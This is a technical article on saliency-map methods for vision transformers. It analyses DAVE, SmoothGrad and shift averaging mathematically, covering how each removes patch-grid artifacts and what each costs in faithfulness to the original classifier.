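The eight-pixel example assumes that a map is the sum of a part that moves with the object and a part that stays fixed. In the slides for DAVE, Wróbel and colleagues present this as a working hypothesis about well-trained models. Real maps fit it only partly, because moving the picture changes the token gradients and, with them, the grid.

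The undo step is exact for flips and for shifts that wrap around, since both only reorder the pixels. A rotation by 13 degrees places the new pixels between the old ones, so the software has to interpolate, and the corners of the picture leave the frame. Rotating the map back cannot fully recover the detail lost to interpolation or the missing corners.

### DAVE: separating the operator from its changes

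DAVE combines transformation averaging with noise averaging, but it does not start from the plain gradient. Wróbel and colleagues first remove a part of the derivative that they consider unstable. To do so, they write every layer of the network in the form

F(X) = L(X)·X + B

where X is the table of tokens that enters the layer, B is a constant (the bias), and L(X) is a linear operation whose coefficients may depend on X. Once X has fixed the coefficients, the layer only multiplies and adds. All the parts of a vision transformer fit this form:

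| Part of the network | What L(X) does | Depends on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | Multiplies each token by a table of weights | No |
| Attention | Blends the tokens with the mixing weights A(X), then applies a fixed table | Yes, through A(X) |
| Layer normalisation | Subtracts each token's mean, then divides by its standard deviation | Yes, through the standard deviation |
| GELU activation | Multiplies each number by a gate between 0 and 1 | Yes, through the gate |
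| Residual connection | Adds the input to the output of another part | Only if the other part does |

The product rule splits the derivative of a layer in two:

derivative of F = L(X) + (change in L as X changes)·X

Wróbel and colleagues call L(X) the effective transformation and the other term the operator variation. They drop the operator variation and multiply the effective transformations of all the layers, which gives one number for each pixel value, as a gradient does.

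GELU is a small example of the difference. It multiplies a number x by a gate φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| x | Output | Effective transformation | Operator variation | True derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.242 | 1.083 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.242 | −0.083 |

In both rows, x times the effective transformation gives exactly the output, which is not true of the derivative. But at x = −1 the effective transformation is positive, even though raising x to −0.9 lowers the output from −0.159 to −0.166, as the negative derivative predicts. DAVE therefore starts from how the network composed its score rather than how the score would respond to a small change.

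### What goes out with the operator variation

The argument for dropping the term is that it can be large even when L hardly changes. For example, L(x) = 1 + 0.01·sin(100x) stays within 1% of 1, but its slope varies between −1 and 1, so near x = 1 the derivative of L(x)·x varies between roughly 0 and 2. Wróbel and colleagues use a similar toy curve to explain the grain in gradient maps. In their conference talk, they also compare DAVE maps with and without the term for pictures of a panda, a butterfly and an airliner.

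A closely related choice is to hold attention weights and normalisation fixed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) traces this practice to work from 2022 and uses it in its own method for ViT-B/16. Letting the full gradient through the attention blocks lowered that method's localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624. This supports the choice when the goal is for maps to highlight the object, but it does not test faithfulness.

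The step also has a drawback, as the two-pixel classifier with the score x₁x₂ shows when x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1. Input times gradient gave each pixel 0.09, for a total of twice the score. If the network uses x₁ as a mixing weight for x₂, the effective transformation is (0, 0.9) and the products are (0, 0.09). These add up to the score, but the bright pixel is assigned zero even though turning it black would reduce the score to zero. In a real transformer, the step likewise leaves out any influence that a pixel has only through the attention weights, which is a serious omission in a network that relies on attention to select information.

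Multiplying the effective transformation by the image also leaves out the contributions of the biases, the position vectors and the class token. These are constants added during the computation, and their contributions must be included to reach the score. The slides list the missing bias contributions as an unsolved problem.

None of this removes the grid, because the effective transformation still passes through E on its way back to the pixels. Wróbel and colleagues show the grid in their intermediate maps and rely on transformation averaging to remove it.

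### DAVE step by step

The software can compute the effective transformation without building the large tables of coefficients. Each layer receives its input twice. One copy passes through as usual, and the other is used only to compute the attention weights, standard deviations and gates. The software blocks gradients through this second copy. This leaves the network's output unchanged, but an ordinary backward pass then returns the effective transformation instead of the gradient.

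The complete algorithm, for an image x and a chosen class, is:

1. Draw random noise and a random spatial transformation.
2. Add the noise to x, then transform the result.
3. Run the network with the blocked copies and take the score of the class.
4. Run the backward pass to get the effective transformation for every pixel.
5. Undo the spatial transformation on this array and add it to a running total.
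6. After 50 rounds, divide the total by 50 and multiply it pixel by pixel with x.

Both Zhou and colleagues and Wróbel and colleagues describe noise averaging at a single noise level as a convolution with a bell-shaped kernel, or a low-pass filter. The filter acts across the space of possible images, not across the picture as a blur would, and removes whatever changes rapidly from one image to a slightly different one. It does not remove a grid that looks the same for all nearby images, so DAVE also needs the spatial transformations.

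The final step multiplies the averaged transformation by the image x. Multiplying the effective transformation at x by x gives the score apart from the biases, but an average over other images does not have this property. For example, suppose the GELU at x = 1 has two noisy copies, at 0 and 2. Their gates are 0.5 and 0.977, which average to 0.739. Multiplying this average by x gives 0.739, whereas the GELU's actual output is 0.841. Multiplying by the image also brings the photograph's own edges into the map, as it does for input times gradient.

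### The settings and how Wróbel and colleagues chose them

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Copies | 50 |
| Horizontal flip | With probability 0.5 |
| Rotation | Random angle between −20° and 20° |
| Shift | Up to 0.1 of the image in each direction, wrapped around |
| Noise | A different level for each copy |

On a 224-pixel image the shifts reach 22 pixels, more than the width of a patch. The general argument for DAVE assumes transformations that barely change the image. A shift of 22 pixels may be small enough, but a mirror flip moves an object at one edge of the image to the opposite edge. For the classifier with the white tag, the flip put half of the map's weight in the wrong corner.

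To choose the rotation range, Wróbel and colleagues rotated 6,000 ImageNet validation images by angles from −180° to 180° and recorded how much the predicted probability of the class changed from its value for the upright image. They examined the median and interquartile range of these changes at each angle for three transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16). For all three, the changes were smaller within 20° of upright than at other angles, so they took this as the range in which a saliency map should rotate with the image.

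A stable probability is weak evidence that the network does the same thing at every angle. Jiao and colleagues argued that a model can give the same answer based on different evidence. Probabilities also hide changes in the score when the network is confident. If a class leads its only rival by 10 points, its probability is 99.995%, and if the lead shrinks to 7, it is still 99.9%. The maps explain the score, which in this case could have changed by 30% of the lead while the probability barely moved. The median also describes a typical photograph, so it may not hold for the particular one a user has. Wróbel and colleagues list the automatic choice of transformations as future work.

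The noise is stronger than the phrase "small Gaussian perturbation" in their paper implies. For B-cos networks, a type designed to be easier to explain, they add noise with a fixed σ of 0.2. For ordinary transformers they draw a number t between 0 and 0.5 for each copy and mix the image with noise ε of standard deviation 1:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x + √(1 − (1 − t)²)·ε

At t = 0.1 this gives 0.9 times the image plus 0.44 times the noise. At t = 0.5 it gives 0.5 times the image plus 0.87 times the noise, so the noise outweighs the image if the pixel values also have a standard deviation of about 1. In that case the formula keeps the overall variance steady, but it also fades the image towards grey. The copies, unlike SmoothGrad's, are therefore not centred on the original image, and averaging over them is no longer quite a simple low-pass filter. Wróbel and colleagues report that the mixture worked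 better for ordinary transformers. They also found that noise affected the predictions of ViT-B/16 more than those of DeiT-III-B/16, but they use the same range of t for both.

They settled on 50 copies because their evaluation scores stopped improving after that. They also plotted how far the running average moved with each new copy, and this distance fell steadily. That is only weak evidence that the average has settled, because the steps would shrink even if the maps differed widely. The 51st copy, for example, can shift the average by only a 51st of the difference between its map and that average. The random error of the average falls more slowly, with the square root of the number of copies. After 50 independent copies it is still about 14% of the typical spread between single maps, and halving it would take 200 copies.

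## Mathematical results on removing the grid

Averaging over more altered copies of the input reduces the random error in the saliency map and brings it closer to a limit. Noise and shifts lead to different limits, and the grid pattern largely disappears only in the limit for shifts.

### Noise averaging is a convolution

If the noise ε has the probability density p, then with more and more copies the SmoothGrad map approaches

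∫ ∇f(x + ε)·p(ε) dε

where ∇f is the plain gradient. For bell-shaped noise, which is symmetric around zero, this integral is the convolution of ∇f with p. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, prove that the average over a finite number of copies is an unbiased estimate of the integral and converges to it. They also use a standard rule for convolutions, which lets the derivative and the averaging change places:

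(∇f) ∗ p = ∇(f ∗ p)

Here f ∗ p is the averaged classifier, whose score for an image is the original classifier's average score over noisy copies of that image. A SmoothGrad map is therefore the gradient of the averaged classifier, apart from sampling error.

The convolution damps any part of the gradient that changes quickly as pixel values change. Suppose that one part rises and falls as a pixel gets brighter and repeats every P brightness levels. Noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by exp(−2π²σ²/P²). At σ = 26 levels, the low end of the usual range for SmoothGrad, the factors are:

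| Part of the gradient repeats every | Share that survives |
|---|---|
| 50 levels | 0.5% |
| 100 levels | 26% |
| 200 levels | 72% |
| Never (constant) | 100% |

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) points out that taking a gradient has the opposite effect. If the score varies as sin(ωx), its gradient is ω·cos(ωx), so faster variation gives a larger gradient. Multiplying by the noise factor gives ω·exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is largest at ω = 1/σ. A SmoothGrad map thus responds most to variation in the score that repeats about every 2πσ levels, so the noise level affects what the map emphasises as well as how clean it looks. This period is 163 levels at σ = 26 and 320 at σ = 51, which is more than the whole brightness range.

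Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels across the map but stay the same when the pixels get brighter belong in the last row of the table.

### The templates survive the noise

In each patch, the averaged map is still Eᵀ times an average token gradient, whatever the number of copies or the noise level. Noise therefore changes how much each template contributes to the map, but not the templates themselves.

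Noise averaging can even make the grid easier to see. In the 12-pixel example, the templates were (1, 3, 3, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Suppose two noisy copies give the first patch the token gradients (1, 4) and (1, −4). The maps are then (5, 7, −1, −3) and (−3, −1, 7, 5), and neither has a bump in the middle. In their average, the second template cancels and only the first remains, so the bump (1, 3, 3, 1) becomes visible. This may be why Wróbel and colleagues single out SmoothGrad when they describe grids in the maps of competing methods.

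This does not prove that every SmoothGrad map has a visible grid, because the averaged token gradients could happen to combine the templates into a flat pattern. However, nothing in the procedure makes this more likely.

### Shifting a 16-pixel stripe

Shifts, by contrast, change where each part of the picture falls within a patch. The argument assumes, as in the eight-pixel example, that a map is the sum of a part that moves with the picture and a fixed pattern G. Shifting the picture s pixels to the right and its map back by the same amount adds G(i + s) to pixel i instead of G(i). Averaging over many values of s therefore spreads the pattern over many positions.

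The calculations below are illustrative and do not come from measured maps. The pattern is a smooth stripe that repeats every 16 pixels, G(i) = cos(2πi/16). The last column gives the height of the stripe that remains.

| Shifts in the average | Stripe that remains |
|---|---|
| 0, 16 and 32 pixels | 100% |
| Every whole pixel from −3 to 3 | 72% |
| Every whole pixel from −22 to 22 | 6% |
| Every whole pixel from 0 to 15 | 0% |
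| 0 and 8 pixels | 0% |

Shifts by whole patches have no effect, because the patch boundaries still fall at the same places in the picture. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding fact about tokens. With wrapped shifts in one dimension and patches of length L, there are only L ways to cut a picture into patches. For 16-pixel patches, a shift of 17 pixels cuts the picture the same way as a shift of 1, except that every patch moves by one place.

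Averaging over 16 neighbouring shifts cancels the stripe because they cover each of its phases exactly once. The range from −22 to 22, which corresponds to DAVE's maximum shift, contains 45 shifts, but covering three full periods would take 48. The three missing shifts would have contributed a total of 2.85 stripe heights, so the average is off by 2.85/45, or about 6% of the stripe's height.

Averaging over only two shifts, 0 and 8 pixels, cancels this stripe but would leave a stripe with a period of 8 pixels at full strength. Patch templates usually contain finer detail as well, so using all 16 shifts is safer. In two dimensions, putting each pixel at every position within a patch takes 16 × 16 = 256 shifts.

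DAVE draws its shifts at random, and 50 random shifts do not cover the phases evenly. If every phase is equally likely, the remaining stripe typically has 1/√50, or about 14%, of its original height. Combined with the 6% from the incomplete range, the total is about 15%. All pixels share the same 50 shifts, so what remains is a faint stripe rather than random grain.

Averaging flattens the pattern but doesn't remove its mean, which still adds the same amount everywhere.

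DAVE also uses flips and rotations, but these are less effective against the grid. A 224-pixel image holds exactly 14 patches in each row, so a mirror flip moves patch borders onto other patch borders. Averaging a template with its mirror image cancels (1, 1, −1, −1) but leaves (1, 3, 3, 1) unchanged, because it is symmetric. A rotation by 20° moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 35 pixels, more than two patches, but a point 10 pixels from the centre by only 3.5. Rotation therefore blurs the grid least in the middle, where the object often is.

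### The Reynolds operator

The stripe result depends on the grid being fixed. A more general result uses the Reynolds operator, which averages over a group of transformations. A set of transformations is a group if it contains the transformation that changes nothing, the reverse of each member, and the combination of any two members. All the wrapped shifts of an image form a group, but the shifts of up to 22 pixels do not, because two shifts of 22 pixels combine into a shift of 44.

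For a finite group with |G| members, the operator turns a map e into

ē(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ T⁻¹ e(Tx)

where the sum runs over every T in the group. This is the same formula as for transformation averaging, but with no member left out. The new map is exactly equivariant, and the proof is short. Let S be any member of the group. Then

ē(Sx) = (1/|G|) · Σ T⁻¹ e(TSx)

Substituting U = TS gives T⁻¹ = S·U⁻¹. As T runs through the whole group, so does U, and the sum becomes S · (1/|G|) · Σ U⁻¹ e(Ux), which equals S·ē(x).

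This proof needs no assumption about how the map divides into parts. It implies, for example, that the equivariant map of a uniformly grey image is flat and has no grid, because every wrapped shift leaves the image unchanged and must therefore leave the map unchanged too, whereas the plain gradient map of the same image can have a strong grid.

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 wrapped shifts, too many to average over for every map. *Equivariant and Invariant Reynolds Networks* (2021) introduces the term "Reynolds design" for a subset of a group that gives the same average as the whole group for a particular function. The 256 shifts within one patch would form a Reynolds design if the grid were strictly fixed and periodic, but they don't in a real network because its token gradients change as the picture moves.

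The operator is also a projection, so applying it a second time changes nothing. It keeps the equivariant part of any map and removes the rest. Physicists use it to correct trained models that break a known symmetry. *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* (2025) approximates the average over a continuous group with random samples, much as DAVE does.

*Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) explains when this is sure to help. If the distribution of the data has the symmetry, the two parts are at right angles to each other. If the correct answer also has the symmetry, then by Pythagoras's theorem

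squared error before averaging = squared error after averaging + squared size of the removed part

so averaging cannot increase the expected squared error. A model of a physical system can satisfy the second condition, because the law it approximates has the symmetry. For a saliency map, the correct answer is whatever the network used, and a network may use the left half of a picture differently from the right.

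### What DAVE's local average guarantees

Wróbel and colleagues expect the prediction to stay stable only under small changes to the image, so they do not average over a whole group. They call their operator "Reynolds-inspired" and prove two properties of it.

Averaging leaves an equivariant map unchanged, because T⁻¹e(Tx) equals e(x) for every T. It also cannot increase a map's norm (overall size), because an average of vectors of equal length cannot be longer than they are. Wróbel and colleagues note that the operator is an exact projection only if it averages evenly over the whole group.

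How much of the grid remains depends on which shifts the average includes, as in the stripe calculation. Neither property implies that the grid gets weaker. An average over shifts of 0, 16 and 32 pixels has both properties but leaves the stripe at 100%.

The bound on the norm applies to all images taken together, not to each one. If a photograph has a map of norm 1 and its shifted copy has a map of norm 3, their average can have a norm of up to 2, twice that of the original. The proof also assumes that the transformations preserve lengths. Flips and wrapped shifts do, but rotations that interpolate between pixels do so only approximately.

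### When the model has the symmetry

The plain gradient of an exactly invariant model is equivariant when the transformation only rearranges pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar extend this result to input times gradient and to Integrated Gradients, provided that Integrated Gradients starts from an image that the transformation leaves unchanged, such as an image of zeros. Gradient Shap, a related method, starts from random images and has no such guarantee. Crabbé and van der Schaar picked out five failures from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, in which the network was invariant but Gradient Shap's maps before and after a shift had cosine similarities between 0.06 and 0.21.

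Their theorem on averaging covers only explanations that need no undo step. They tested it on explanations that report which human concepts a network has detected, using heartbeat recordings and FashionMNIST. The invariance score rose steadily with the number of shifts in the average and reached 1 when the average included all of them. The Reynolds proof provides the corresponding guarantee for saliency maps.

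The algebra in both proofs works for any model, including one that treats left and right differently. However, Crabbé and van der Schaar state their theorem for invariant models and advise users to enforce the symmetry only if the model has it, because otherwise the explanation shows a symmetry that the model lacks. Even for invariant models, they prefer a method that is symmetric by design to one that needs averaging.

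Being almost invariant is not enough. Let δ(x) = f(Tx) − f(x) be the change in the score when T rearranges the pixels. Differentiating both sides gives

T⁻¹ e(Tx) − e(x) = ∇δ(x)

for the plain gradient e. The mismatch between the two maps is the slope of δ, not its size. If δ varies as 0.01·sin(100x), the score never changes by more than 0.01, but the maps can differ by 1.

Crabbé and van der Schaar observed this kind of failure in practice. They trained image classifiers whose design strongly favours invariance to rotations and reflections but does not enforce it. The predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, while the equivariance of the gradient broke down. Saliency maps also lost much of their equivariance in convolutional networks that had learned near-invariance from randomly shifted training examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar did not test vision transformers.

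### How closely vision transformers meet the condition

*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia and colleagues, 2023) examines how each part of the network responds to shifts. When the tokens shift, the outputs of normalisation, full attention and the small network applied to each token shift with them. The patch embedding lacks this property for shifts by part of a patch, and the position vectors lack it for any shift because they stay in place while the picture moves.

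They trained several models on ImageNet and measured how often a picture and its shifted copy received the same class. The figure was 85.6% for the base model and 86.6% for a smaller one. In Twins, another design, badly chosen shifts of a few pixels cut accuracy from 80.57% to 62.40%. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found similar consistency, between 86.7% and 90.0%, in four other designs under wrapped shifts. Ordinary shifts, which move part of the picture out of the frame, gave 92.4% to 93.9%.

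These figures are too low for exact invariance, and they probably understate the problem for saliency maps, because the score can change without changing the winning class.

Training can bring a network closer to equivariance. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examines hundreds of trained models and reports that transformers can be more equivariant than convolutional networks after training. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) found that training on transformed images usually makes a network's internal features more consistent but does not guarantee equivariance.

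Nishankar and colleagues compared maps directly on Swin-T, a smaller version of Swin-B. Shifting pictures by whole windows changed the network's output slightly. The rank correlation between the original and shifted maps was only 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient method, but about 0.90 for their own method, HiLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the layers. Low equivariance in a gradient map therefore comes partly from the method, not just the network.

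Their theory treats plain vision transformers as exactly equivariant under shifts by whole patches. According to Ding and colleagues' analysis, this cannot be true of a model with fixed position vectors, such as ViT-B/16, because each patch is paired with a different vector after the shift.

Other researchers have built the symmetry into the network. Ding and colleagues let the picture's content determine where the patch grid starts, so that the grid moves with the picture, and replaced the position vectors with a convolution. Their models gave the same class after every shift tested, with slightly higher accuracy than before. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues reached at least 99.98% consistency with a similar approach, but only for wrapped shifts. For ordinary shifts, their redesigned models scored 93.2% to 94.1%, hardly better than the originals. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) is about 99% consistent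 under shifts of a fraction of a pixel, but it needs more computation.

Such a network can satisfy the condition and still produce a grid. Its pixel gradient passes through Eᵀ like any other, so each patch still shows the same templates. But the patches now move with the picture, so the grid is part of the equivariant map, and moving the maps back and averaging them would not weaken it.

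## Mathematical results on the loss of faithfulness

An averaged map is the exact gradient of a classifier, but usually not of the one the user is running. How serious this is depends on how much the two classifiers differ and on which image changes the map is supposed to predict the effects of.

### The averaged classifier

For noise, the fact follows from the rule that lets the derivative and the averaging change places. A more direct argument also covers shifts and flips, and works for any number of copies. Fix n noise patterns εₖ and n transformations Tₖ, and let the averaged classifier give each image x the score

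f̄(x) = (1/n) · Σ f(Tₖ(x + εₖ))

By the chain rule, the gradient of each term is Tₖᵀ·∇f(Tₖ(x + εₖ)), where Tₖᵀ is the table for Tₖ with its rows and columns swapped. If Tₖ only rearranges pixels, this swapped table is the reverse rearrangement, Tₖ⁻¹. The gradient of the averaged classifier is therefore

∇f̄(x) = (1/n) · Σ Tₖ⁻¹ ∇f(Tₖ(x + εₖ))

The right-hand side is an averaged map, computed by altering the image, taking the plain gradient, moving that gradient back and averaging the results. The equation no longer holds if the derivatives are squared before averaging. Rotations satisfy it only approximately, because rotating a map back with interpolation is not exactly the same as applying Tᵀ.

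Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, mention the version of this result for noise and add that averaging predictions over noisy copies can make the predictions more robust. Anyone who also used the averaged classifier for predictions would have a perfectly faithful map, but would have to run the network once per copy.

Otherwise, the averaged map can mispredict how the original classifier's score changes. For example, averaging the classifier that reads the white tag in the bottom-left corner with its mirror image gives a classifier that adds half the brightness of the bottom-left corner to half that of the bottom-right. If the bottom-right corner gets brighter by 0.2, the averaged classifier's score rises by 0.1, as the averaged map predicts, but the original classifier's score does not change.

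Averaging removes ∇f − ∇f̄, the gradient of the difference between the original and averaged scores. If shifting a picture never changes its score, then f̄ equals f and shift averaging changes nothing. So when wrapped shifts clean up a map, the original score must have depended on where the picture lay in the frame, and the cleaned map no longer shows that dependence.

The classifiers f̄ and f may give almost the same scores to every photograph and still have very different maps, because a tiny difference in score can change quickly with the input. Users can check part of this without extra computation, because averaging already runs the network on every copy. If the mean of those scores is far from the original score, the map describes a classifier that behaves differently from f on that picture. A close match is weaker evidence that the map is faithful to f, because the slopes can still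 differ.

### Why DAVE does not fit the derivation

DAVE averages effective transformations instead of gradients, so its map need not be the gradient of any classifier. For the two-pixel score x₁x₂ used earlier, with x₁ as the mixing weight, the effective transformation is (0, x₁). No function has this gradient, because if the first entry is zero everywhere, the function does not depend on x₁, and its derivative with respect to x₂ cannot equal x₁. Averaging over zero-mean noise ε does not change this, since the average of (0, x₁ + ε) is still (0, x₁).

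Wróbel and colleagues accept the departure but argue that averaging over transformed copies restores the changes in the operator that are consistent across nearby images.

The two-pixel score shows how that can work. Swapping the pixels changes the effective transformation to (0, x₂), and moving it back gives (x₂, 0). The average over both versions is (x₂/2, x₁/2), exactly half of the true gradient (x₂, x₁). Its entries, multiplied by the corresponding pixels, add up to the score. This is a very favourable case because the score stays the same after a swap and each pixel serves once as the mixing weight. Attention in a real network has no such symmetry, so there is no reason to expect a complete repair.

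### One decisive pixel

A linear classifier is the simplest test of an averaging method. Its gradient is the same table of weights w for every image, so noise averaging returns w unchanged at any noise level and with any number of copies.

Shift averaging does not. Suppose that the score is the brightness of a single pixel, so that w is 1 at this pixel and 0 everywhere else. When the picture moves by s pixels, the classifier still reads the same place in the frame, where a different part of the picture now lies. Moving the map back puts the weight on that part. With every whole-pixel shift from −22 to 22 in both directions, the weight ends up spread over 45 by 45 positions:

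| | Decisive pixel | Each of the 2,024 pixels around it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Noise averaging | 1 | 0 |
| Shift averaging | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The averaged classifier is the mean brightness of a 45 by 45 pixel square, about 4% of a 224 by 224 image, so the map does not single out the one pixel that matters.

With 50 random shifts, as in DAVE, the map would consist of at most 50 scattered pixels. The decisive pixel would be among them only if one of the shifts happened to be zero in both directions, which has a probability of about 2.4% if all 2,025 shifts are equally likely. (For a linear classifier the effective transformation equals the gradient, so DAVE's other changes play no part in this.)

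The loss would be much smaller for a classifier that recognises a bird wherever it sits in the frame, because its evidence moves with the picture and the maps line up again. The loss affects evidence tied to a position, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of a scan or a fault in the camera. The patch grid is also tied to a position, and the same 45 shifts reduce a 16-pixel stripe to about 6% of its height.

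### One rapid oscillation

Noise averaging has a different blind spot, the rapid changes with brightness that the convolution damps. To see where the damping factor comes from, let the score depend on the brightness x of one pixel as sin(ωx). For a noisy copy,

sin(ω(x + ε)) = sin(ωx)·cos(ωε) + cos(ωx)·sin(ωε)

The noise is symmetric about zero, so sin(ωε) averages to zero. The average of cos(ωε) is exp(−σ²ω²/2). The averaged score is therefore exp(−σ²ω²/2)·sin(ωx), and its gradient is the original gradient multiplied by the same factor.

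SmoothGrad can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Take the score 10·sin(a/10) + 0.1·b, where a and b are brightness levels from 0 to 255, and let a be 126. The plain gradient is about (1, 0.1). The sine has frequency ω = 0.1, so noise with σ = 26 multiplies the gradient for a by exp(−3.38), or 0.034. SmoothGrad therefore gives (0.034, 0.1), with a value for b about three times that for a. But raising a by 16 levels adds almost 10 to the score, while raising b by 16 adds only 1.6.

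Shift averaging would preserve this kind of evidence if the evidence moves with the picture. If every pixel contributed to the score through the same oscillating function, shifting the picture would not change the score, and the averaged map would equal the plain gradient.

| Part of the gradient | Noise averaging | Shift averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed to a place in the frame (patch grid, tag in the corner) | Keeps it | Spreads it out |
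| Changes rapidly with brightness (grain, dependence on fine shades) | Shrinks it | Keeps it if it moves with the picture |

Both procedures add up gradients with fixed weights and use no information about where a pattern came from. They therefore treat the patch grid the same way as the white tag, and meaningless grain the same way as a real dependence on fine shades of grey. DAVE applies both procedures, so it can lose evidence of both the tag and the dependence on shades of grey.

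### Distance from the plain gradient

Several theorems describe the loss of faithfulness for networks in general. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) starts from the use of saliency maps to study the data rather than the network. For example, researchers have used them to find the part of a retinal photograph related to anaemia. If two equally accurate networks, trained on different patients, produce different maps, the researchers learn little about eyes from them. But a programmer looking for the cause of one network's mistake wants to see that network's peculiarities.

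Ye and Farnia measure instability by how much a map can change, on average, when one training example is replaced. Their proofs assume a network that alternates tables of weights with a simple activation function, without biases or attention. The weights and inputs must have limited size, and the training loss must change smoothly with the weights. The step size of the training must shrink over time, to at most c/t at step t. Under these conditions the upper bound on instability has the form

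constant × σ^(−1/(βc + 1))

where β limits how fast the slope of the training loss can change. More noise therefore gives a lower bound. The introduction of their paper describes an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but the theorem gives that rate only when βc is close to zero. With βc = 1, halving the bound takes four times as much noise.

Their other bound concerns fidelity, by which they mean closeness to the map without noise. For an image with m numbers, SmoothGrad is at most

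Λ·σ·√m

away from the plain gradient, where Λ depends on the sizes of the weights. The reasoning is simple. Noise moves the image by a distance of about σ√m, which is 388σ for a 224 by 224 colour image. If the gradient can change by at most Λ per unit of distance, the average gradient can't be further away than the product.

A bound like this requires a gradient that changes gradually. The gradient of ReLU, a common activation that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Just to the right of zero the slope is 1, but the average slope under symmetric noise is close to 0.5 however weak the noise, so the difference does not shrink with σ.

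Both results are upper limits on the error, so the error need not rise when the limit does. For the linear classifier, for example, SmoothGrad is at distance zero from the plain gradient at every noise level. The evidence for an actual trade-off comes from experiments in which Ye and Farnia trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate halves of the training data, for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) and for ImageNet. As σ grew, the two networks' maps moved closer together, and each network's map moved further from its plain gradient.

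Part of that closeness could arise because averaging usually makes gradients smaller, and two small maps are close together even if they highlight different pixels. The overlap between the 500 highest-ranked pixels does not depend on the gradients' size. For two ResNet-50 networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 pictures, averaging raised this overlap, measured as shared pixels divided by all pixels in either top 500, from 0.061 to 0.122. That is roughly 57 shared pixels out of 500 without noise and 109 with it, so most of the top pixels still differ between the two networks.

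The overlap between a ResNet-50 and Swin-T rose from 0.025 to 0.068. A measure of visual similarity usually rose too. But for Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, after smoothing it stayed at 0.201 for plain gradients and fell from 0.268 to 0.242 for Integrated Gradients.

### Robustness against faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, study changes to the image rather than to the training data. They call an explanation robust if an attacker cannot alter it much by disturbing the input. They prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model already has robust explanations. For other models, smoothing makes explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four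 network designs.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) independently support the robustness part of the claim by proving that a modified version of SmoothGrad that produces sparse maps is certifiably robust against such attacks.

The faithfulness half of the theorem depends on how faithfulness is defined. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with normally distributed disturbances and ordinary distance, Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to the squared distance between the map and the plain gradient. The plain gradient then has a perfect score by definition, and any smoothing that changes the map must lower the score. The theorem is still true, but it cannot show whether the plain gradient was the right standard.

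Tadesse and colleagues also point out that a map can have the best possible faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and simplicity at once only if the gradient is constant, as it is for a linear model. For other models, they consider the noise level a poor way to control the balance between these properties, because varying it can change faithfulness and robustness in unexpected ways. They propose instead giving each property an explicit weight and computing the map that minimises the weighted sum of the errors.

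### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures smoothness and faithfulness on one scale. It treats a saliency map as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, and computes their average frequency, weighted by the power of each wave. This average, called the expected frequency, is higher for grainy maps than for smooth ones.

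The explanation gap is the squared distance between the gradients of the original model and of the model that the explanation really describes, which for SmoothGrad is the averaged classifier. For many methods nobody can write this second model down, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a substitute, the difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the map in question. They averaged the values over 1,000 images, with these results (multiplied by 10,000):

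| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| The same design with a smooth activation | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

The first two networks learned from Imagenette, a small selection of ImageNet classes. The other two are standard ImageNet models.

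Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the grain in a plain gradient reflects a real property of the network. Their main theorem is that when neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, as they are in photographs, a score that changes abruptly with pixel values has a gradient with more fine detail across the picture. The kinks in ReLU add such abrupt changes. When the researchers replaced each kink with a smooth curve and trained the network from scratch, the expected frequency of the plain gradient fell from 0.390 to 0.202. This was lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the original network, and it left little fine detail for SmoothGrad to remove.

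This method is attractive because the smoother map belongs to the network that the user runs. For their comparison, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette once a network reached 60% accuracy. When they let training continue, the smoother networks ended with lower accuracy than those with ReLU. The method also can't help someone who has to explain an existing network, because it replaces that network with a different one.

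The gap for ViT-B/16 is close to zero, but the substitute measure is too weak to show that noise averaging barely reduces faithfulness in a vision transformer. The measure does not change when a map is shifted or rotated, which Mehrpanah and colleagues list as an advantage, so a map that highlighted the wrong side of the picture could still have a gap of zero. In the 1,000-photograph benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues, SmoothGrad placed the highest pixel of ViT-B/16 maps inside the object's box much more often than the plain gradient did, so the maps can differ a lot while their average fineness stays the same.

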